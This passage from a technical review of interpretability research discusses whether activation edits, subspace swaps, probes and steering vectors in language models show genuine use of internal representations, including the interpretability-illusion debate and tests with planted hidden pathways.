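If the natural activations are 0 and 4 and the altered ones are 5 and 1, the best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 4 with 5, so the distance is 1. As a baseline, the researchers measured the distance to the natural activations that each intervention was supposed to imitate. All three methods exceeded this baseline, including mean-difference edits, which only add a fixed vector.

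Grant and colleagues stress that this does not invalidate the methods or the conclusions drawn from them. The measure compares whole sets of activations, so it cannot show which individual edits went wrong or whether later layers respond to the difference.

### When the difference is harmless

An unusual activation is harmless if its unusual part does not affect later layers. For example, if the next weights *W* give *Wv* = 0 for some vector *v*, adding *v* to the activation does not change the output of *W*.

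Later layers may also use only one aspect of a number, such as its sign. Suppose two numbers rise and fall together on real inputs, as in (1, 1) and (5, 5), but later layers use only the sign of the second. Swapping in the second number from (1, 1) turns (5, 5) into (5, 1), which never occurs on real inputs, but the output stays the same because 1 and 5 are both positive.

Whether a difference between edited and natural activations is harmless depends on the claim under test. A vector that doesn't change the model's final answer may still change an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer. Unusual activations are sometimes necessary, such as when editing Othello-GPT's board into a position that no game can reach.

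### How an edit can activate a silent unit

Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which a mean-difference edit gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Its activation has four numbers, which feed three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The network answers "class A" if the three units sum to more than zero, and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a class-B activation should change the answer to A:

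| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds in both cases, but in the first it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every activation the model produces on its own. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would not notice this.

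Grant and colleagues note that the first edit stops working when its result is moved to the nearest mixture of real class-A activations, and they take this as confirmation that the hidden unit was responsible. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both edits, and its sum is zero. The projection therefore also cancels the second edit, which used only a unit that is active on real inputs, so losing an effect after such a projection does not prove that the effect came through a hidden pathway.

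An edit may also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. To illustrate this, the researchers added a third answer, C, and a number *k* that depends on the context. The scores are now:

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3
- B: always 0.25
- C: unit 3 + *k* − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins ties with B. After the first edit, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores *k* − 0.5. The network answers A when *k* is 0.5, as intended, but C when *k* is 1. On the four natural activations, it answers C only when *k* exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested the edit only at low values of *k* would miss the problem, and no experiment can cover every context.

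### Training swaps to stay close to natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term, the counterfactual latent loss, to the training of the swap. For each swapped activation *ĥ*, they find natural activations that have the variable values *ĥ* is supposed to have, and average them to get a target *h*\*. In the earlier story about the key, the target would come from stories in which the key really is in the box and the rooms match the original. The loss penalises differences in distance and angle:

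*L*_CL = ½‖*ĥ* − *h*\*‖² − ½cos(*ĥ*, *h*\*).

Training then minimises ε*L*_CL + *L*_DAS, where *L*_DAS is the usual loss for producing the right answer and ε sets the weight of the new term, *L*_CL.

This was tested with Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model derived from Llama. For small values of ε, the swaps diverged less from natural activations and were as accurate as before, or possibly slightly more so.

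They also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the coordinates assigned to a variable, using a small network that sorted synthetic data into ten classes. Swaps trained with this loss alone had an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for swaps trained only on answers. Both were over 99 per cent accurate. Maps trained with the new loss on one cluster of classes also did better when tested on another. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence was associated with better transfer, and divergence explained 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy.

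The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and a small remaining difference could still activate a hidden pathway. The loss also requires natural activations with the right combination of values. These were rare in the 7-billion-parameter experiment, so the researchers generated a matching input for every swap. An unreachable Othello board has no matching input. Even a perfect match to the target may not be enough, because the target is an average of natural activations and may not behave like a natural activation itself. In the small network above, averaging the two class-A activations gives a sum of zero, which the network classifies as B.

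### A direction that works by combining two useless ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a specific way for a subspace swap to mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output. The hidden activation is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃:

- *h*₁ varies with the input, but the output weights ignore it. It is *disconnected*.
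- *h*₂ could affect the output, but it is zero on every real input. It is *dormant*.
- *h*₃ carries the input to the output.

Now swap from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ and leaves out *h*₃:

1. The original activation is (1, 0, 1), and the counterfactual one is (5, 0, 5).
2. Their positions along the direction are 0.71 and 3.54, a difference of 2.83.
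3. Adding 2.83 times the direction to the original activation gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network answers as if its input had been 5, although *h*₃ is still 1. Swapping *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone would have no effect, because the output ignores *h*₁ and *h*₂ is zero in both runs. When the swap is along their combined direction, the difference in *h*₁ between the runs determines how much *h*₂ changes.

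### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like Sutter and colleagues' example about Mary and John, where the correct answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this record to copy the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Its output weights reduce a hidden activation of 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the activation's dimensions have no effect on the network's output.

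The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this hidden activation that would reverse the order of the names, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on names and sentence templates absent from the training data. The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced the correct name's lead in score over the repeated name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the repeated name scored higher on average.

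| What the experimenters swapped | Reduction in lead (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward activation, whole | −8 | 0.0 |
| Feed-forward, learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

In the feed-forward network, removing the part of the direction that the output weights ignore eliminates most of the swap's effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly favors the correct name. Neither happens with the residual-stream direction. Later layers together read every dimension of the residual stream, so the ignored part there is the part that the three main name-copying heads ignore.

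When Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. Such a direction therefore depends more on where the layer is in the network than on what the layer has learned. The researchers expect similar directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it.

This would also explain why ROME could change facts at layers where Hase and colleagues' tracing had not located them. In the middle layers of the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's weight edits with an intervention on one direction, and that intervention also relied on an ignored component.

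### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reproduced the main measurements, finding that about 4 per cent of swaps succeeded in the feed-forward network and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They agree that such directions will be common, but regard them as a feature of the geometry of activations. They object that the test for an illusion would also reject good explanations.

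Their example is *h*₃ in the copying network, the unit that carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping a value of 5 in for a value of 1 along only the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect remains.

This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1 and expect this to make the loss larger, but the rescaled swap gives exactly 5. The remainder of the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without rescaling. Neither version of the test singles out the misleading direction, because the output weights of a network with one output respond to only one direction. The example shows that the test can fail in a very small network, but it is weaker evidence about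 GPT-2, whose output weights respond to 768 directions.

Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2 per cent success rate as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. They distrust the reduction in lead because it can be large even when the probabilities barely change. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves but the answer stays the same. In GPT-2, however, the typical lead corresponds to odds of 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7 per cent would lower them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because three such components together would reverse the answer.

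Another objection is that, in the experiments on facts, the researchers trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may simply produce one memorised answer. This objection weakens the evidence from GPT-2 XL but does not apply to the name experiment, which used new names and templates.

The main disagreement is over what counts as part of a model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the feed-forward network might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, in which case a swap that changes only one of them would reveal something real. They consider this unlikely because it would have to happen in many layers, and because random weights produce the same effect. They also concede that the labels in the copying network depend on the choice of axes, since a rotation can make the misleading direction look like the one that carries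 the signal. For GPT-2, they therefore have to assume that attention heads and feed-forward layers are the right units of explanation.

### Checking whether an edit used a hidden pathway

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a different preprint from the colliding-discs study, Liu and Chen (2026) tested several checks on cases where the true mechanism is known. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, designing the pathways to stay inactive on every test prompt. The models had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, or between "he" and "she". If an intervention works only while the added pathway is switched on, it works through the wrong mechanism.

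Distance to natural activations did not reliably identify these false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. False successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small edit change the answer. The copying network shows the same pattern. Swapping *h*₃ gives (1, 0, 5), 2.83 from the nearest natural activation, while the misleading swap gives (3, 2, 1), only 2.45 away.

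Using random edits of equal size as a control doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, because an optimised direction may find one that a random direction rarely would. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of distributed alignment search's successes relied mainly on those pathways. Repeating the search on a layer with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did, is a stricter control for a learned direction.

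**Applying an edit at partial strength** can reveal a threshold. In the three-unit network, the edit that works through unit 3 has no effect until it reaches two thirds of its full strength, whereas the other edit's effect is proportional to its strength from the start. Exceeding an edit's normal strength is also risky. Liu and Chen learned directions on unmodified Pythia models, added the pathways, and then applied the directions at 0.2 to 4 times their normal strength. When the pathways drove neurons out of range, 39 to 63 per cent of the successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. However, a misleading edit can also produce a smooth response, as in the copying network, where half of the misleading swap moves the output exactly halfway, from 1 to 3.

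Testing an edit in **new contexts** can reveal side effects, such as the unexpected answer C, and directions that work only on their training examples. But the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 worked on new names and templates, so a hidden pathway can pass this test too.

Liu and Chen's own test reruns the edited model while keeping each neuron in later layers within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. The test identified false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove neurons out of range. The AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

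In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range activity. The exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions. In that setting, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task depended on out-of-range activity, but without a planted pathway they could not confirm that the mechanism was wrong. The low rate elsewhere is only partly reassuring, because the same test missed at least 97 per cent of false successes from planted pathways that stayed in range.

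### When an edit fails

An edit can also fail because it damages the activation, even when the model does use the variable. In the three-unit network with *k* = 1, the first edit produces C instead of A. The same vector turns the other class-B activation into A through a normal unit, so an experimenter who saw only the first edit might wrongly conclude that the network does not use this direction.

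Before concluding from a failed edit that a variable is unused, the experimenter should check that predictions unrelated to the variable have stayed the same, and try a smaller edit. The experimenter can also swap in the whole activation from a real input that has the desired value. If the swap works and the edit does not, the layer carries something the answer depends on, and the edit may have damaged the activation or used the wrong direction. If the swap also fails, damage is a less likely explanation, but the model may still have a second copy of the variable elsewhere, as Llama did with the order of the characters in the belief stories.

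## Pretrained language models: situations and places described in text

A model's response to an edited story is harder to check than its response to an edited game board, because a short program can list every legal move but no program can list every sentence that may follow the story. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) illustrates this difficulty with a text about a chest that contains only a key. After the sentence "You pick up the key", the chest is empty, although the text doesn't say so. The next sentence may use the key or describe something unrelated, but it can't describe someone taking an apple out of the chest. A program can therefore reject some continuations but can't identify a single correct one. A model with no record of the chest's contents could still write acceptable sentences most of the time.

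Stories also leave some facts unspecified. A list of Othello moves determines the contents of every square, but a text adventure may not yet have revealed whether an old key fits a door. Each statement about the situation can be true, false or unknown, and an edit that makes one statement true should leave unrelated unknown statements unknown.

A pretrained model can also give the right answer without using the record under test. It may have read the answer many times in training, or it may favour one answer. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) asked language models yes-or-no questions about short conversations. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was right on 98.7 per cent of the questions whose answer was "no", but only 17.0 per cent of those whose answer was "yes". An edit that changed this model's answer from "yes" to "no" might only have pushed the model back to its usual answer.

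### Emptying a second beaker

The first test of this kind avoided most of these problems by using very simple situations. Li, Nye and Andreas studied BART and T5, two transformers in which an encoder reads the text and a decoder writes the continuation. They fine-tuned both models on texts from Alchemy and TextWorld. Alchemy texts state the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts come from a computer-generated adventure game with rooms, containers and objects.

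In Alchemy, linear probes on T5's encoder recovered the final contents of 75.5 per cent of beakers, compared with 62.7 per cent for assuming that nothing had changed and 64.9 per cent for probes on a random network. In TextWorld, the probes got every fact right for 96.9 per cent of entities and pairs of entities, compared with 81.8 per cent for always guessing the most frequent state. They recovered the complete situation much less often, in 14.3 per cent of cases in Alchemy and 53.8 per cent in TextWorld.

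The two kinds of text differed in where the model stored this information. In Alchemy, only the words that first described a beaker revealed its final contents. (Those words can reflect later instructions because the encoder, unlike Othello-GPT, lets every position use the whole text.) In TextWorld, probes read an object's state almost as well from mentions of some other object, with an accuracy of 93.2 per cent instead of 94.6. Replacing the activations at one object's mentions would therefore have left copies elsewhere. The researchers ran their swap only in Alchemy, using computer-generated instructions:

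1. Write two texts with the same starting contents. The first ends by draining the first beaker completely, and the second ends by draining the second beaker completely.
2. Run the encoder on both.
3. In the encoding of the first text, replace the vectors at the words describing the second beaker with those from the second text. The mixture should now represent two empty beakers, although neither text describes that situation.
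4. Let the decoder write the next instruction, and check whether it tries to drain, pour or mix the contents of an empty beaker.

The table gives the percentage of instructions that fit each situation:

| Encoding given to the decoder | First beaker empty | Second beaker empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, first text | 96.2 | 21.6 | 20.4 |
| BART, second text | 24.1 | 87.7 | 16.1 |
| BART, mixture | 86.7 | 64.8 | 57.7 |
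| T5, first text | 93.0 | 40.8 | 37.9 |
| T5, second text | 37.9 | 87.2 | 29.1 |
| T5, mixture | 86.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |

In T5, the swap worked almost as well as a text that really empties the second beaker (84.5 per cent compared with 87.2). In BART, it had about two thirds of the effect of such a text. The edit was also fairly specific, because most instructions were still consistent with the first beaker being empty, although that share fell by 9.5 percentage points in BART and 6.2 in T5.

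The score has the same weakness as an intervention that removes a chess piece the model was about to move. A decoder would score well if it stopped mentioning the second beaker, even if it had no record that the beaker was empty. A harder test would be to swap in a different amount of liquid and check the amounts in later instructions. Li, Nye and Andreas also leave open whether errors in a model's record of the situation cause its incoherent continuations.

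Tests on more natural text have been less specific. Vashistha and colleagues changed a few words in a conversation, for example from "he didn't" to "he did" in reply to a question about whether Noah left oranges in the garage. On their hand-written set, no model answered the original question and all its variants correctly for more than 49.0 per cent of conversations. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the two best models, answered 78.6 per cent of the original questions correctly.

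To find the layers responsible, the researchers copied a whole layer's activations from the altered conversation into the original one, at all matching words. Separately, they set each layer's feed-forward output to zero. Because both interventions affect everything the layer represents about the conversation, they can show which layers affect the answer, but not whether the model uses a record of where the oranges are.

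### Keeping only what the goal requires

A task may require only an incomplete record of a situation. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) gives the example of objects in boxes. A model needs only the counts to report how many objects each box contains, but it must represent which box the key is in to predict what happens when someone moves the key to another box.

One study tested this idea with a planning task in which a model moves objects between containers until the contents match a description. In one example, the model's character stands at a basket that holds a creature and a letter. Only the creature should stay there, so the best next action is to pick up the letter. A crown in another container is already in the right place.

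A model could represent this situation at several levels of detail. The most general level keeps enough information to predict the result of every action. A coarser one keeps only the value of each action, written *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), which is the highest total reward obtainable after taking action *a* in state *s*. A simplification φ of this kind may treat two states as the same only if all their actions have the same values:

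φ(*s*₁) = φ(*s*₂) implies *Q*\*(*s*₁, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*₂, *a*) for every action *a*.

The coarsest level preserves only the best action. In the example, "the letter, in the nearby container" would be enough.

Li, Cao and Cheung trained probes for each level on models from the Pythia, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Models that performed the task reasonably well tended to keep the goal-related levels and drop details needed only to predict the world. Models that performed near chance kept none of the levels well.

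This finding affects what an edit can show about partial use. If an experimenter tries to move the crown in the model's record and the next action stays the same, the model may have a complete record in which the crown is irrelevant to that action, or no record of the crown. Changing the goal so that the crown matters would help distinguish these cases. A model can also use all of a record that covers only part of the situation, which is different from using part of a complete record.

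The evidence comes from probes, so it shows what can be decoded from the models' activations but not whether the models use it. The probes also read only the last position, from which the model predicts its next action. Earlier positions could hold a fuller record, as they did in the belief-tracking stories.

Li, Cao and Cheung suggest that the Othello probes may also have read a goal-related summary, because the set of legal moves reveals most of the board. This seems doubtful for a single position, because recolouring a disc can leave the legal moves unchanged.

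### Latitude, longitude and dates

For real places, the relevant facts come mostly from training rather than the prompt. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes explained 91 per cent of the variance for places around the world, but only 36 per cent for places within New York City. Similar probes explained 84 per cent of the variance in historical figures' years of death.

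A place's location was about as readable when nothing in the prompt required it as when the prompt asked for the place's coordinates. Its readability is therefore a poor guide to whether the model is using it at that moment.

It is also unclear that the models represent coordinates at all. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country, with a value of 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe could then compute

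latitude = 46 × France + 36 × Japan + …

and place every French city near the middle of France. The model would represent only the country, and the probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Leaving out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164 in the largest model, where random predictions would give 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, and note that a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

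For their causal tests, they used the probes to find individual neurons whose activity varied with place or time, and then intervened on those neurons. They regard the results as strong evidence that the models use these features. However, an effect from one neuron is only indirect evidence that the models use the latitude, longitude and date directions, each of which combines thousands of numbers.

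A specific test of the map would be to move one city's representation along the latitude direction. If the model uses latitude, its predictions about the city's climate and nearest neighbours should change together, while its predictions about language and currency stay the same. If the direction is instead a sum of country features, the predicted language and currency may change as well.

### Steering an object above, below or behind another

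Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied positions described in a prompt, such as "The cup is above the table. The book is to the left of ..." They trained probes on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to recognise six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. They then extracted a three-dimensional subspace from the probes' weights, with a direction for each relation.

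To change a relation, they added the intended relation's direction to the activation at the final position, just before the model answered a question about where the object was. They counted an edit as successful if the answer contained the intended word. Out of 100 cases for each relation, edits succeeded in all 100 for above, below and left, 79 for right, 62 for in front and 5 for behind. The overall success rate was 74.3 per cent.

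Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses this spatial representation when it generates text. The high success rates for some relations show that the added vectors can control the answer, but not that they moved an object in the model's representation of the scene. As in Han and colleagues' swaps, the edit comes just before the answer, so adding a direction for "above" may only raise the probability of the word "above". The main results also include no success rate for unedited runs or for random vectors of the same size.

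Questions about consequences of the edit would help distinguish these explanations. If the edit moves the book from the left of the cup to its right, the cup should be to the left of the book. A vector that only promotes the word "right" would lead to the wrong answer to a question about the cup. Making the edit earlier, at the words for the book, would also leave the model more layers and positions in which to work out the new arrangement.

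Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is difficult to steer because it consists of several words, but that doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, had by far the lowest success rate. Steering may also fail because the model doesn't encode the two relations as opposite ends of one axis. On a measure of how well opposites line up, where 1 is perfect, left and right scored 0.96 in layer 24, while in front and behind scored 0.11. In the three-dimensional subspace, the second pair scored 0.995, so the subspace may omit information that the model uses to tell them apart.

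### When an ablation repairs as many answers as it breaks

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied depth and distance probes like those from the bracket experiments to pretrained models. In the main task, the models had to find the shortest path between nodes in a small tree given in the prompt. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its steps before answering, got 88.5 per cent of the paths exactly right.

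The researchers trained a five-dimensional probe for the distance between nodes and a one-dimensional probe for depth. They then deleted the probes' six directions from layer 31 at every step while the model produced a new answer. Accuracy fell about as much as when they deleted the six directions along which activations varied most during the model's written reasoning. It fell somewhat more when they deleted the six directions along which activations varied most at the node names.

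This result shows that the deleted directions matter to the model, but it is only weak evidence that they matter because they encode depth and distance. To avoid overfitting, Dawes and colleagues had restricted their probes to the ten directions of greatest variance, which account for about 90 per cent of the total in most layers. Six random directions out of thousands are a weak control because they contain very little of what the model represents at the nodes, while any six directions chosen from these ten are likely to contain much of it. A closer comparison would delete other combinations of the same ten directions.

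The deletion was probably also incomplete. Probes that used more than ten directions performed better, so some information about the tree lay outside the deleted subspace.

For school mathematics problems, the researchers used another language model to label which earlier steps each step of the written reasoning depended on, and probed for this structure. Deleting the distance directions made the reasoning model lose 20 of its 364 correct answers (5.5 per cent), compared with 10 (2.7 per cent) for random directions. Deleting depth as well did slightly less damage than deleting distance alone, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise. A chat model of the same size lost 33.8 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 6.2 per cent for random directions. The researchers interpret this larger loss as a sign that the chat model's computation is more fragile, not that it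 represents hierarchy more strongly.

These figures cover only problems that the model had originally solved, so an ablation could break answers but not repair any. A third task, finding the common ancestor of two nodes, shows why this matters. The reasoning model answered 33 of 82 questions correctly, or 40.24 per cent. The counts below follow from the reported percentages:

| Directions deleted | Correct answers kept (of 33) | Wrong answers repaired (of 49) | Correct in total (of 82) |
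|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Depth and distance | 17 | 16 | 33 |
| Random | 24 | 11 | 35 |

Deleting the probes' directions changed 16 answers from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed at 40.24 per cent. Testing only the questions the model originally answered correctly would have suggested a loss of almost half.

One explanation is that the model was close to its limit on this task, so even a small disturbance could change its answer. If every answer were redrawn with a 40 per cent chance of being correct, about 13 correct answers would stay correct and about 20 wrong ones would become correct. Deleting the probes' directions gave roughly this result. It therefore disturbed the model's answers more than a random deletion did, but did not make the model worse at finding common ancestors. Depth was highly decodable, since a probe's estimates had a correlation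 of 0.91 with the true depths on questions from this task and a related one. But the deletion test gives little reason to think that correct answers depended on the deleted directions.

### Steering towards future events in a story

A model may also carry information about events that it has not yet written. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another language model then marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, a change between characters (a social event) or a change in the outside world. An event could have more than one label.

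Linear probes applied at the end of each event predicted the labels of later events. The researchers scored the probes by average precision, which is 1 if a probe ranks every event with a label above every event without it. A probe that rates all events equally has an average precision equal to the label's frequency. In all four models, the probes beat this baseline for at least the next four events.

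But some of what happens next is predictable from the story so far. To measure how much, Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computed from the story up to that point. For the next event in OLMo-3.1-32B's stories, the average precision over the three labels was 0.472 for the baseline, 0.611 for the better of the two main text embeddings and 0.701 for OLMo's own activations. The text alone was therefore enough to get more than half of the activations' improvement over the baseline. For events further ahead, the activations had no reliable advantage over the text embeddings in any model.

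The researchers then steered OLMo by adding the direction of the probe for social events at one layer, from the end of the prompt through every word the model wrote. The table shows the change in the average percentage of events that were social, over 100 stories in each condition. Strength 1 is the natural standard deviation of the activations along that direction.

| Strength | Pushed towards social events | Pushed away from them |
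|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 |

Edits at strengths 16 and 32 had large effects in the intended directions. A random direction of the same size lowered the percentage by 6.6 points at strength 16 and 7.8 at strength 32, so the increases can't be a general effect of disturbing the model. But at strengths 1 and 2, which keep the activations within or near their normal range, the researchers detected no effect. The strong edits move the activations far outside that range, so they are much better evidence that the direction can control OLMo's stories than that OLMo uses it when writing normally.

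Pushing towards social events also affected other kinds of events. At strength 16, it reduced changes within characters by 7.0 points and changes in the outside world by 9.8 points. The scoring did not force these reductions, since an event can have several labels. At strength 32, the push also left 7 of the 100 stories with no main events.

A readable direction may not give any useful control, as with Gemma-4-31B. Its probe for upcoming social events had an average precision of 0.673, almost the same as OLMo's 0.679, although social events were rarer in Gemma's stories. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering had no reliable effect up to strength 4. At strength 8, steering in either direction reduced the share of social events, and most of the stories degenerated, as did all of them from strength 16 on.

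Even in OLMo, the edit was applied at every word, so it could have worked by making the whole text more about relationships. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that the activation at the end of one event determines the next event. An experimenter could test this by editing the activation only at the end of an event, keeping it within its normal range, and checking whether the type of the next event changes.

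## Maps learned from a prompt: represented by the model and mostly unused

A prompt can also define a world that no training text describes. If a researcher invents a grid on which "apple" lies next to "bird", a model can learn the layout only from the prompt, whereas it might answer questions about a real city using what it learned in training.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4 × 4 grid and took a random walk over it, moving one square up, down, left or right at each step. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list of words. After enough steps, the model put most of its next-word probability on the last word's neighbours in the grid. The researchers then averaged each word's activations over the most recent part of the walk. In a late layer, the 16 averages formed the grid when plotted along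 their two directions of greatest variation.

When the words already had an order, the model represented the new map alongside that order. For days of the week placed on a scrambled ring, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the usual order, and the next two showed the new ring.

### Measuring the shape of a map

Dirichlet energy measures how close neighbouring words are in the activations. With *h*ᵢ as the average activation of word *i*, it is

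*E* = Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖², summed over pairs of neighbours.

A model could reduce this energy to zero by giving every word the same activation. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, therefore divide it by the same sum over all pairs. They also use distance correlation, the correlation between the distance separating two words' activations and the number of steps between the words on the map. A good map has low energy and high distance correlation.

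Take four words in a line, apple–bird–milk–sand, and activations of a single number each:

| Activations, in order | Sum over neighbours | Sum over all pairs | Normalised energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 20 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

The second row has "bird" and "milk" in each other's places, and both measures get worse.

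### Continuing the walk after a short interruption

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and *inert* otherwise. A map could therefore be deployable for continuing a walk and inert for answering a question about it. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B, using grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

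The first experiment placed the same kind of walk in two positions. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, so the next word continued it directly. In the other, the walk was part of the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the reply. Across 1,000 random arrangements of the words, the models reliably named a valid neighbour when the walk was in the reply but struggled when it was in the user's message. Yet both measures of the map were about equal, and slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. Longer prompts of 1,500 words or pairs did not help.

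The model may fail for a reason unrelated to the map. When the walk continues directly, the last token is the current word, and the model can look up what followed that word earlier. After an interruption, the last token is a formatting marker, so the model must first find the word where the walk ended. A model that only copied earlier pairs of words would have the same difficulty.

### Two steps down

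In the second experiment, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples of a rule such as "two steps down". One example might pair "city" with "wing", the word two squares below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. Prompts usually included ten examples, but only six for two steps on the 4 × 4 grid, where eight words have another word two squares below them.

All four models did poorly. Their best results on grids were about 40 per cent, for one and two steps on the 4 × 4 grid. For one-step rules, Lepori and colleagues calculated how often a model would be right if it picked randomly from the neighbours it had seen in the walk. This gives 53.3 and 52.1 per cent on the shorter and longer lines, and 33.3 and 31.2 per cent on the smaller and larger grids.

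Two-step pairs never occur side by side in the walk, but on the 4 × 4 grid a different shortcut works almost as well. The six examples use 12 of the grid's 16 words and the question uses another, so the answer must be one of the remaining three. A model that picks one of those three at random is right a third of the time, so a score of 40 per cent is hardly evidence that the model used the map at all.

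When the prompt listed the words with their coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent on the 4 × 4 grid for both rules, so difficulty learning rules from examples does not fully explain the models' trouble. However, written coordinates give the models more than a usable map, because they also remove the need to extract positions from activations.

Lepori and colleagues also found that the map was less accurate in the activations of words in the examples than in those of the same words in the walk. They take this as a sign that the models do not carry the map over to the examples. Part of the difference could come from the measurement, because each word occurs less often in the examples, which makes its average noisier and raises the normalised energy.

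The larger gap in the evidence is that Lepori and colleagues did not edit or delete the map. Low accuracy alone does not show that the map has no effect on the model's behaviour. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a map that is faithful and causally used but still produces behaviour that makes the map look incoherent.

### Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5

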